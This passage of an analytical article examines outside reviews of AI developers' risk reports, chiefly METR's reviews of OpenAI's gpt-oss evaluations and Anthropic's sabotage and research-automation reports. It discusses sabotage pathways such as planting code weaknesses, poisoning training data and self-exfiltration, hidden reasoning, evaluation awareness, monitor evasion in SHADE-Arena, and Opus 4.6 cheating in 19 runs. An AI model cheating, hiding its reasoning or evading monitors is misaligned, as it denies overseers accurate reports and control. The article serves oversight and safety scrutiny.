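OpenAI says it adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. METR counts 8 as implemented and describes one more, the request for clear criteria, as partly addressed. OpenAI counts that request as implemented, which probably explains the difference. By METR's count, OpenAI followed 5 of the 7 recommendations on elicitation but only 2 of the 6 on additional tests.

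OpenAI's totals for all three reviewers are harder to reconcile. It reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and labelled 12 of them high-urgency. It says it acted on 11, including 9 of the high-urgency ones. If METR made 17 of the 22, SecureBio and Kang made the other 5. But METR made only 6 of the high-urgency recommendations, which leaves 6 for SecureBio and Kang, one more than their total. OpenAI may have merged or split some recommendations when it counted them.

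The model card's appendix lists ten adopted recommendations instead of eleven. It explains why OpenAI rejected three high-urgency ones, which leaves eight others without a public explanation. This doesn't affect the safety conclusion, but readers can't verify how much of the advice OpenAI took.

### The undisclosed criteria for "High"

METR wanted to know what a model would have to do to count as High, such as which expert baselines it would need to beat. OpenAI published baselines for its biology tests, but no rule for deciding from the results whether a model counts as High.

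| Biology test | Expert baselines | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Retrained gpt-oss above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | All models above |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | All models above 63%, none above 80% |
| ProtocolQA | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | All models below 42% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | All models below |

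The consensus baseline is the score that the experts' most common answers would get. The choice of baseline decides whether the models beat the experts on the tacit-knowledge test, and it could also decide the overall verdict. Suppose a model counted as High if it beat the experts on most of the five tests. The retrained gpt-oss would have reached High with a tacit-knowledge baseline of 63%, which would have given it three passes, but not with a baseline of 80%, which would have given it two. OpenAI may well use a more sensible rule, but outsiders can't check it.

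The ProtocolQA baselines are also inconsistent. OpenAI calls 54% the consensus baseline in the model card, while Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th percentile. The label doesn't affect the result here, because the models also scored below the median. However, OpenAI lists clearer baselines among the improvements it made after the review.

Because OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, it did not need an exact threshold for High capability. If o3 was below High and the retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3, then gpt-oss was also below High. Outsiders could test whether gpt-oss was weaker, as SecureBio did, but they could not check OpenAI's judgment that o3 was below High. The threshold can't have been far above o3 in biology, since OpenAI was by then treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

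METR raised the matter again after OpenAI had published the paper. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry. Pre-registration means fixing the criteria before seeing the results, so that nobody can change them to suit the outcome. But OpenAI did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or its procedure. The reviewers could therefore assess the measurement, but they could not judge the thresholds or confirm that OpenAI had set them in advance and kept to them.

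Confidentiality is a weak reason for withholding the thresholds from METR, which had signed a non-disclosure agreement and had already seen details of the retraining data. METR would prefer OpenAI to publish its thresholds and keep them the same across models. As a compromise, it suggested that OpenAI could update them regularly if it showed them to the public or outside reviewers before any test that used them.

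OpenAI also told METR that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. Pre-registered thresholds could still inform such a process, but if that is all they do, they constrain the company less than the term suggests. There is a case for some discretion, since a rigid rule applied to the uncorrected version of ProtocolQA might have given the wrong result. OpenAI later relied on expert assessments as well as test results when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a newer model.

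### Why OpenAI chose a methodology review

OpenAI argued that independent tests would probably not have revealed the worst case, because so few outsiders could carry out the retraining. It thought outsiders could contribute more by examining its methods and evidence.

This is a good argument about the retraining itself. A reviewer with weaker tools would probably have produced a weaker model, and its low scores would have seemed to confirm OpenAI's. Expertise would have been a bigger obstacle than cost. The attacker in OpenAI's threat model has a budget in the millions, and the company could have funded a reviewer's attempt on that scale. Even a less skilful attempt would have had some value, because a different team might have tried something that OpenAI's staff had not. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the model's maximum capability.

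The argument is a much weaker reason to avoid independent testing altogether. Outsiders can test a model without retraining it, as SecureBio did with the version OpenAI had already retrained for biology. OpenAI reports no equivalent outside test of the version it retrained for cybersecurity. The difficulty of retraining also doesn't explain why OpenAI kept its thresholds from the reviewers.

OpenAI did allow independent testing of later models before release. SecureBio had access to two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's filters for biological content switched off. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. OpenAI hasn't released the parameters of either model, so an attacker can't download and retrain them. SecureBio could therefore do useful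 tests without retraining the models, the step that had made gpt-oss so hard for outsiders to assess.

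## Anthropic's sabotage risk reports: what reviewers corrected and what surfaced later

METR reviewed two of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports claim by claim, a 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and a 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. Unlike the set of tests that the gpt-oss reviewers examined, each report makes a long argument in which tests are only part of the evidence. In both cases Anthropic corrected parts of its argument and METR agreed with the conclusion. A month after the 2026 review, Anthropic disclosed an error in the training of Opus 4.6 that METR had not mentioned.

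### The claim under review

Anthropic uses "sabotage risk" to mean the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A model might do this if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. The term does not cover deliberate misuse by people. For Opus 4, Anthropic examined nine "pathways" to catastrophe, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models, or copying its own parameters out of the company. None of these would be a catastrophe in itself, but each could help lead to one.

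Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low on all nine pathways. It relied heavily on three general claims about Opus 4:

- it is unreliable at complex tasks, especially long ones;
- it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to;
- it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

The claims depend on each other. A model that often makes mistakes on long tasks would probably also make mistakes when hiding something, and a model that hides things badly would probably have revealed any dangerous goals during testing. If the claim that the model hides things badly is overstated, the claim that it has no dangerous goals is weaker too.

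Little depended on the 2025 report, because the models were already in public use and Anthropic (2025) had already decided that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which its policy would require such an argument. Anthropic called the report an early pilot. An outside commentary, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, described the conclusion as unsurprising but the precedent as important, because no developer had previously published anything so close to a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use).

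### How METR rates an argument

METR rates each major claim on "adequacy of information", which concerns gaps that the developer could easily fill by explaining or sharing more, and on "analytical rigor", which concerns whether the evidence supports the claim as confidently as the developer makes it. METR also grades each individual objection by severity:

| Severity | Effect on the report's main conclusion |
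|---|---|
| Minor | Very unlikely to change it |
| Significant | Creates real doubt about a claim, but leaves the main conclusion standing |
| Critical | Likely to affect it |

METR found no critical issues in either report. The scale rates each flaw by how much it affects the conclusion, so a reviewer who agrees with the conclusion will rarely find a critical issue. The number of significant issues is therefore a better guide to how well Anthropic argued than to how dangerous the model is. METR often excused gaps in the 2025 report on the grounds that Opus 4 had limited capabilities, so the same gap could be significant for a weak model and critical for a stronger one.

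### The 2025 review: a checklist and one interview

METR's official review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the report. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also let the team speak to Apollo Research, another outside tester, about an early version of Opus 4, and gave it sample data from earlier tests for misaligned behaviour.

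METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of ten assumptions, which included:

- no training had silently reduced a capability relevant to the risk thresholds;
- the model did not do large amounts of reasoning outside its visible text;
- training had not directly penalised the model for writing about deception, cheating or similar behaviour in its chain of thought;
- nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose, even in earlier versions;
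- METR's access was good enough to get results close to the best that Anthropic had seen;
- Anthropic was not withholding anything else that researchers would consider essential.

A developer can answer such questions wrongly without lying, because the person filling in the form may not know what every training team did. METR tried to guard against this by asking Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers. It also arranged to interview employees who had not read them, so that it could compare what they said with the written answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could also contact other employees privately.

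By the time METR published its review, it had managed to interview only one Anthropic employee. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one person could hardly have known enough to confirm all ten assumptions. At least one of Anthropic's original answers was wrong, and METR doesn't say whether Anthropic corrected it before or after the interview. METR also could not publish the answers, so outsiders know which assumptions it asked about but not which ones Anthropic confirmed.

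METR followed up with requests for more detail in five areas:

| What METR asked about | What Anthropic provided |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the monitors that look for bad behaviour | Unpublished evidence |
| A "deceptive AI" persona in early versions, and how Anthropic dealt with it | Unpublished evidence |
| Calculation of the growth in effective compute between models | Some of the method, then further details |
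| Training pressure on the chain of thought | A new investigation that undermined its first answer |
| Whistleblowing about the report or the documents it relied on | A statement that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risks |

METR also considered running Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of transcripts in which models misbehave. It dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the behaviours in the collection did not closely match those the monitors were meant to detect. As a result, METR had to judge the monitors from evidence that Anthropic had selected.

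### The correction about the chain of thought

The request about training pressure led to the clearest correction in the review. According to METR, Anthropic revised parts of the report once it could no longer call the pressure negligible. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the document Anthropic published about that model, later described how the company had dealt with such pressures in Opus 4 and two other models.

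*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid training against the chain of thought. If so, whoever completed the checklist may have wrongly assumed that the company had a firm practice of avoiding it.

The correction affected the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a deceptive model would almost certainly have given itself away, because it would have had to devise an effective strategy without writing any of it down. METR replied that the model might leave out misaligned reasoning without any strategy, either naturally or because training had taught it to. The second possibility was more plausible once Anthropic had found evidence of training pressure. METR rated this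 as a significant issue and only "mostly" agreed with the claim. It still agreed that the overall risk was low, partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much with an undetected goal.

This was an assumption error, and METR could not have found it in the report alone.

### The effective-compute estimate

Anthropic used effective compute to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. A modest increase in capability would make an unpleasant surprise less likely and experience with the older model more relevant.

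The figure is harder to check than ordinary training compute because it depends on "compute multipliers" as well as the number of operations. These multipliers express how much more each operation achieves with better algorithms. Using half the true multiplier would halve the estimate, even if the operation count were exact. METR initially received little information about the method. Anthropic later explained how it had estimated the multipliers and whether Opus 4's final score on the software test SWE-Bench was in line with extrapolations from early in its reinforcement learning. The score is a partial cross-check because it does not come from the compute calculation, but Anthropic supplied both sets of data, and METR could not directly verify the estimates.

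The public can check even less because Anthropic redacted the estimates and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR considered this appropriate, but noted that no other redacted material mattered to its assessment of the claims. At METR's recommendation, Anthropic added a statement that it had shared an estimate with the reviewers. METR also had its own time-horizon measurements of both models, which gave it some protection against a mistake in Anthropic's figure, at least for software tasks.

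### What remained after the revisions

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. More changed than these counts show, because some of the remaining issues were new and Anthropic had dealt with others that METR raised informally. METR doesn't list the issues it removed, so readers can't tell how many were factual errors and how many were unclear explanations.

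Three significant issues remained. The first was that Opus 4 might have learned to leave misaligned reasoning out of its chain of thought. The second was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic relied heavily on its alignment tests, but METR thought Opus 4 might recognise a test without reasoning about it, which would make its good behaviour weaker evidence. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions needed to undermine safety research or corrupt training data. METR pointed out that current models might conceivably manage such actions if the company took no precautions.

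Most of the minor issues concerned evidence that was weaker than Anthropic thought. For example, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would struggle with complex tasks because it was easy to trick into breaking its rules. METR considered the two largely unrelated. Anthropic also cited exercises in which auditors had identified models that it had deliberately trained to misbehave. METR replied that the misbehaviour had been common and easy to trigger, so the exercises were weak evidence that auditors could find rarer or subtler faults. None of the 12 published issues is an arithmetic error.

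### The internal reviewers

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the same reports from inside the company, so it should have been better placed than METR to find wrong statements about training. But in the clearest known case, METR says Anthropic investigated the chain of thought because METR had asked for details, not because of the internal review.

METR's account isn't detailed enough for a fuller comparison. METR lists the team's drafts among the materials it received for both reviews, but it attributes no findings to them and doesn't say where the two reviewers disagreed.

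The arrangement also made the reviews less independent of each other. In 2025 METR received the internal team's draft shortly after starting its own work. If both reviewers raised the same objection, METR might have thought of it independently or picked it up from the draft. Anthropic could have avoided this by collecting each reviewer's initial objections before letting either see the other's work. That would also have shown which errors each reviewer found that the other missed.

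### The 2026 review of Opus 4.6

Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 had a more formal purpose than the pilot. The *Sabotage Risk Report* explains that Anthropic had committed to writing one for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, which meant it would not have to rely on difficult, subjective judgments about whether a model had crossed the next threshold for AI research. But Anthropic had always planned to publish the report shortly after launch, so the review came too late to influence the initial release.

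The review was also much quicker. Anthropic sent METR the report on 11 February 2026, METR returned a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic supplied a revised report on 3 March. METR wrote a separate review of each version and recommends the review of the February version because it assesses the report as first received (METR, 2026).

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes asking Anthropic more than two dozen questions, some of which led to several rounds of messages. It does not mention an assurance checklist or employee interviews.

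Anthropic now made four general claims. It argued that its standard training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals, and that its alignment assessment had found no such goals in Opus 4.6. It also argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment, and that Opus 4.6 was too limited in its hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm with Anthropic's safeguards in place.

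After Anthropic revised the report, METR removed two significant and six minor issues. Counting the issues listed in each version gives the following totals, with the 2025 figures for comparison:

| Stage | Significant issues | Minor issues |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, before revision | 6 | 17 |
| 2025, published review | 3 | 9 |
| 2026, report of 11 February | 8 | 15 |
| 2026, report of 3 March | 6 | 9 |

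Anthropic resolved half of the significant issues in 2025 and only a quarter in 2026, when it had less time and was writing about a more capable model. The issue totals are only roughly comparable, since a reviewer can split one objection into several.

One of the two significant issues that METR removed concerned the source of misalignment. Anthropic had argued mainly that reinforcement learning was unlikely to create dangerous goals. METR pointed out that such goals could also come from pre-training or supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. After the revision, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim about standard training. The other issue was that Anthropic had not clearly stated which capabilities sabotage would require. METR wanted a clear statement, ideally one that tests could prove wrong.

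A developer can resolve an objection by adding evidence or by deleting the disputed sentence, and METR doesn't say which happened for most of the issues it lists as removed. METR rated its agreement with the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide misaligned goals from the assessment as "uncertain" both before and after the revision.

### What METR learned in correspondence

Some of the most useful facts came out in private messages. Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.5 to scan its reinforcement-learning environments (the tasks and scoring rules a model practises on) for any that might reward a model for seeking power. None scored above 18 out of 100. Anthropic mentioned in a footnote that the scan had failed for "a small minority" of environments. METR learned that the figure was 4% and that staff had briefly reviewed those environments by hand. This and the results of further scans persuaded METR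 to downgrade the issue from significant to minor.

Anthropic also ran SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task while a monitor watches. It reported that Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read the model's reasoning, but then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments. The error made the model look more dangerous than it was, as the faulty version of ProtocolQA had. But METR's reaction was sensible, because the same lack of care could just as easily have hidden a danger.

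### Why METR still agreed

METR's main objection in 2026 was that the alignment assessment might not be sensitive enough. Some evidence for this came from its own time-horizon measurements, in which it found 19 runs where Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. METR cautioned that it had run the two models on different infrastructure and had not checked them for cheating in the same way. The cheating made METR suspect that the model had other unnoticed faults, though it did not suggest a plan to cause a catastrophe.

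METR also thought Anthropic had too little evidence of an upper limit on Opus 4.6's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It had not run tests that seriously tried to draw out and directly measure the model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said its confidence was based partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its capabilities.

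Public use is good evidence of a model's capabilities, because thousands of users will probably notice if it can do far more than its developer believed. It is weaker evidence about sabotage, because Anthropic expected much of the risk to come from use inside the company, where models get the most powerful access earliest. For outside users, Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage and relied on voluntary reports of problems. A few weeks without a major incident would therefore rule out frequent, obvious sabotage, but not rare or subtle sabotage.

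### The error that Anthropic disclosed in April

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it had released to a small group of customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had given reward code, the program that scores a model's attempts during training, access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments.

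The same error had affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gave no percentage for either model.

How much this matters depends on the scoring program. One that only checks whether software passes its tests would ignore the extra text. But in some cases the scorer was a preference model, an AI model that rates another model's output, and it could have given higher scores to reasoning that looked better. Training would then have encouraged the model to write reasoning that looked acceptable, whatever it was actually doing. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview, but thought it might plausibly have improved the model's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets.

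### Whether METR missed it

In February, Anthropic stated that it did not train models in ways that would directly reward their reasoning for looking a particular way. It acknowledged one indirect incentive, from early training on transcripts produced by older models. The April report repeats the statement almost word for word but adds "generally" and describes the error. The February report, which METR reviewed, therefore contained a faulty premise.

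In both versions of its review, METR disputed Anthropic's suggestion that a reassuring result from mathematics would probably hold in other fields, but it did not object to the faulty statement about training in the next sentence.

Redwood Research points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a separate, much smaller error in the Opus 4.6 system card. That error exposed chains of thought to scoring in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. The system card was one of METR's stated sources, so METR could have compared it with the sabotage report and noticed that the premise already had a known exception. This is speculation, but asking about that exception might have uncovered the larger error, just as METR's request for details had led to a correction in 2025.

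Anthropic could have told METR about the larger error in time only if it found the error by 3 March. Anthropic writes that it identified errors in its training processes during the development of Mythos Preview. This suggests that its own staff found them, but the company doesn't say who or when. If they found the larger error by 3 March, Anthropic had a chance to correct the sabotage report and didn't take it.

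It is also unclear what METR asked. The 2025 checklist included an assumption about penalising the chain of thought, but METR mentions no checklist in 2026 and has not published its questions. Anthropic had offered public reassurance about the previous model in December 2025, when it added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 system card stating that it still refrained from training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). METR probably did not knowingly withhold the larger error, since the only change it reports making for confidentiality was to reword a minor issue about the scale and training of Opus 4.6.

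On this evidence, METR overlooked a visible exception to one of Anthropic's premises, but there is no sign that it overlooked the larger error. That error was in the training code, and METR was working from a report, a system card and written answers.

### A check that could have found it

Redwood Research suggests that someone at Anthropic could have looked at 100 random examples of what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes were affected, as with Mythos Preview, a sample of 100 would include at least one affected episode more than 99.9% of the time, and a sample of 36 would include one 95% of the time. The reviewer would still need to know that the chain of thought was not supposed to be there. For the smaller error, 100 random examples would have less than a 1% chance of including an affected episode, so the check would need to focus on important parts of training, such as the end.

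Redwood Research also proposes an automated test that changes only the chain of thought in a finished episode, rescores it, and checks whether the score changes. It estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 would have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are an outsider's guesses, and Redwood Research calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic speculation. But the sampling argument holds regardless of how the error arose, and the effort seems small for a company that has to assure others about its training.

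To scan for power-seeking incentives, Anthropic had given Opus 4.5 extensive information about each environment, including the full training codebase, which probably contained the faulty code. But Anthropic asked the model only about goals and incentives, not about what the reward code could access.

Knowing about the error would probably not have changed METR's overall verdict. Anthropic had placed little weight on the chain of thought, warning that no frontier model could be trusted to give a complete account of its reasoning. METR was already uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals, and it had agreed with Anthropic's conclusion anyway. METR would most likely have raised the error as one more significant issue, as with the training pressure on Opus 4.

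Redwood Research is more concerned about the repetition. It counts three separate incidents in which Anthropic exposed chains of thought to scoring or oversight, and argues that such mistakes could be disastrous with more powerful models. Anthropic did not think the errors in developing Mythos Preview posed significant safety risks at that level of capability, but conceded that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. The company's August 2026 risk report again covered the exposure of chains of thought to grading, according to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

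## Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report: a capability claim resting on 16 staff answers

On 8 May 2026 METR published a review of the argument in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) about the danger that AI could automate scientific research. The argument takes up five of the report's roughly one hundred pages and is much shorter than the ones about sabotage. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from this automation as "very low", and most of its case depended on how 16 employees had answered one question.

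### Why Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic worries that automated research could speed up a field such as weapons development, or AI itself, so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries or between people and machines. It thinks more could be at stake here than in any other danger it covers. Its argument for a very low risk had four steps:

1. Opus 4.6 can't yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
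2. It is therefore far from automating all of the company's AI research.
3. AI research is a good early indicator for other fields, so the model isn't close to automating those either.
4. The risk is therefore very low.

Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most of one in-house set of machine-learning tasks, so those tasks could not measure how much more it might be able to do. On another set, based partly on scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects, it scored 0.613. The designer of those tasks had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The model solved only about 21 of 45 hard software problems from a public benchmark, but fixing software is only part of a researcher's job. Anthropic also tracked how fast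 its models were improving and thought progress had been fairly steady, but it had low confidence in this.

The remaining evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it carry out tasks). Anthropic included people who worked on infrastructure and maintenance to make the group more representative. Some of the respondents' experience was with earlier versions of the model.

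### How five worrying answers became none

Eleven of the 16 chose the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The other five gave answers implying a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five by direct message and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic wrote in the February report that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. It omitted the five original answers and the follow-up from that report, although it had disclosed both in the model's system card.

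Anthropic then told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly said the threshold was not met, which was the counting error. METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

METR also found a copying error. The survey question was about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but Anthropic left that word out of the report. The omission made the result sound stronger, because a model that can't replace a researcher after modest improvements might still do so after major ones. METR could find the error only because Anthropic had shared the survey questions.

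### How much the miscount mattered

Fifteen answers of "below 50%" could come from 15 people who all think the chance is 1%, or from 15 who all think it is 49%. The survey results would be identical. Whether the count is 15 or 16 makes almost no difference to this problem, as the possible range for the group's average estimate shows:

| Answers used | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
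|---|---|---|
| First answers: 11 below 50%, 5 at 50% or more | 16% | 66% |
| Anthropic's summary: 16 below 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Corrected summary: 15 below 50%, 1 unknown | 0% | 53% |

Correcting the count raises the upper end by three percentage points, but the follow-up messages had a much larger effect. If the five original answers meant 50% or more, the average estimate was at least 16%, which would be hard to describe as very low. After the follow-up, the average could be as low as zero.

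The revised answers may well be better than the original ones. Anthropic gave METR summaries of the conversations, and METR saw no reason to think anyone had strongly pressured the five. But Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied more risk. If some of those five had misunderstood the threshold, some of the other 11 could have misunderstood it too, perhaps by imagining a harder one. Anthropic could have avoided this bias by asking all 16 to explain their answers.

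### The errors that a recount would miss

METR listed nine problems in its original review, and only two of them were mistakes in counting or copying:

| Problem | Kind of error | METR's grade |
|---|---|---|
| An unanswered question counted as a "no" | Counting | Significant |
| The word "modest" left out | Copying | Minor |
| No option lower than "<50%" | Method | Significant |
| Title and wording that could invite low answers | Method | Minor |
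| Follow-up of worrying answers only | Method | Minor |
| Only 16 responses | Method | Minor |
| Staff assumed to be good judges of AI's effect on their work | Assumption | Significant |
| AI research assumed to be an early indicator for other fields | Assumption | Significant |
| Rapid acceleration without full automation left out | Omitted scenario | Significant |

The 50% option made sense for the survey's original purpose. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model had crossed a threshold, defined as a better-than-even chance of replacing an entry-level researcher, and any answer below 50% puts the model under that threshold. The problem arose when Anthropic used the same answers to support a claim about the level of risk, because a 40% chance is below the threshold but not very low.

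Replacing an entry-level researcher is much easier than automating a whole research company, so even a 40% chance of the former might mean a tiny chance of the latter. This difference helps Anthropic's case, but Anthropic didn't estimate how large it was. It also helps less if a model can be dangerous before it automates everything.

METR's objection about acceleration concerned that possibility. Progress could be very fast if humans only chose the direction of the work, yet staff could still truthfully report that the model could not replace a human colleague because it lacked judgement about what to work on. Staff did name such weaknesses in the survey, such as an inability to manage ambiguous week-long tasks or decide what to prioritise.

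The framing of the survey could also have lowered the answers. Anthropic called it the "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after a stricter level of safeguards in its safety policy, and told respondents that it was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. Employees therefore knew that a high answer could bring new obligations for their employer. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it was reasonable to state the survey's purpose, but that this wording could push people towards understating what the model could do.

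Even neutral wording would not make staff good forecasters. METR's earlier randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's reports about how AI affects their own work. It especially doubted that employees could judge the most a model might achieve after spending little time with it. The 16 respondents' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Differences between their jobs must explain some of that range, but it still gives little reason to think the estimates are precise.

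The small sample matters less than these problems, and METR graded it as minor. If the 15 clear answers had come from a random sample of staff, as many as 18% of all staff could still have held the opposite view, at 95% confidence (17% with 16 clear answers). A larger survey would only measure staff opinion more precisely.

METR thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early indicator, but wanted an argument for it. A model might become dangerous in biology or cybersecurity first. Anthropic could have compared the model with human experts in several fields, or asked experts to try to automate their own work. METR did not investigate the question deeply because it lacked expertise in those areas.

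### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research and that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But METR was "uncertain" whether the lack of full automation was enough to justify the low rating. Anthropic privately gave METR some useful extra evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and data on how staff used it, but METR still needed evidence from outside the company to be convinced.

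METR's own tests and months of public use also affected how severely METR graded the flaws. Without this outside evidence, METR would have requested much more information and might have rated some of them as critical.

Public use also partly tested the staff forecast. Anthropic had published its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 by 6 February, so the three months in the survey question had passed when METR published its review. Nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. But Anthropic may not have tried very hard to turn Opus 4.6 into a substitute researcher during those months, since from 24 February its staff could use an early version of the stronger Mythos Preview.

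### What Anthropic changed

METR wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one that allowed for two later changes. METR expected Anthropic to state that one respondent had never directly answered, and to add the word "modest". It promised a further review if the public version contained any other changes that affected its opinion.

Those edits would fix the two counting and copying errors but none of the other seven problems. METR's verdict was the same in both versions. For future surveys, it recommended adding an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting respondents enter any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording and details of how long each person had used the model. It suggested tracking measures that might reveal acceleration earlier, such as the efficiency of algorithms and spending on AI research.

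The review came too late for the next release. METR officially began work on 6 March and sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, concluded that the new model did not dramatically change the picture from the February report, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its baseline was therefore an argument that METR publicly called inadequate a month later.

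In the same document, Anthropic described its threshold for automated AI research as compressing two years of progress into one. This fits METR's point about acceleration better than a test of whether a model can replace one employee does, though Anthropic doesn't credit METR for it. By August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", according to a news report on the investment platform Webull. Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

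A newer test gives more direct evidence than the staff survey of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. According to thezvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on it, and Model 2, an unreleased internal model, scored 62.8%.

### The sections METR did not review

METR's May review covered only automated research and left out the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones as "low", with substantial uncertainty.

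The argument about known weapons relied heavily on classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic assumed that an attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and argued that the classifiers would make such sustained help very hard to get. It also reported exempting some users from the classifiers, including up to 10,000 at a life sciences company, US government users with security clearances, and "a few hundred total users" beyond these.

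This list left out a far larger group, the outside contractors Anthropic pays to talk to its models and rate the answers for training feedback. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its blocking classifiers had not run on any of this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

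The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and stopped the system from recording the traffic for review. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic concluded that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them.

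Anthropic already checked for faults of this kind by regularly sending the same test prompts to its own service and to the versions hosted by Amazon and Google, to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same content everywhere. But the systems it listed in February did not include the contractor platforms, and in August it acknowledged that it had not considered these platforms "as a risk surface". Adding up the listed exemptions again would not have revealed this omitted scenario.

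An outside reviewer might have found the gap by asking for a list of every way to reach a model without going through the classifiers. But as with the checklist answers about chain-of-thought training, the answer would have depended on what the person replying knew, in this case about the contractor platforms. Sending a few prohibited test prompts through a contractor's account would have been more reliable.

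The Next Web doesn't explain how Anthropic discovered the gap. In April 2026, the month the gap ended, an outsider told the company about a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview with no blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic may have found the wider gap while investigating this tip, but that is a guess.

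### The revised estimate and the check behind it

Anthropic now rates the biological risk its models posed in February as "low", up from the "very low" it originally published. The change must concern known weapons, since Anthropic had already rated the risk from novel ones as low. A separate change in the August report got more attention. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

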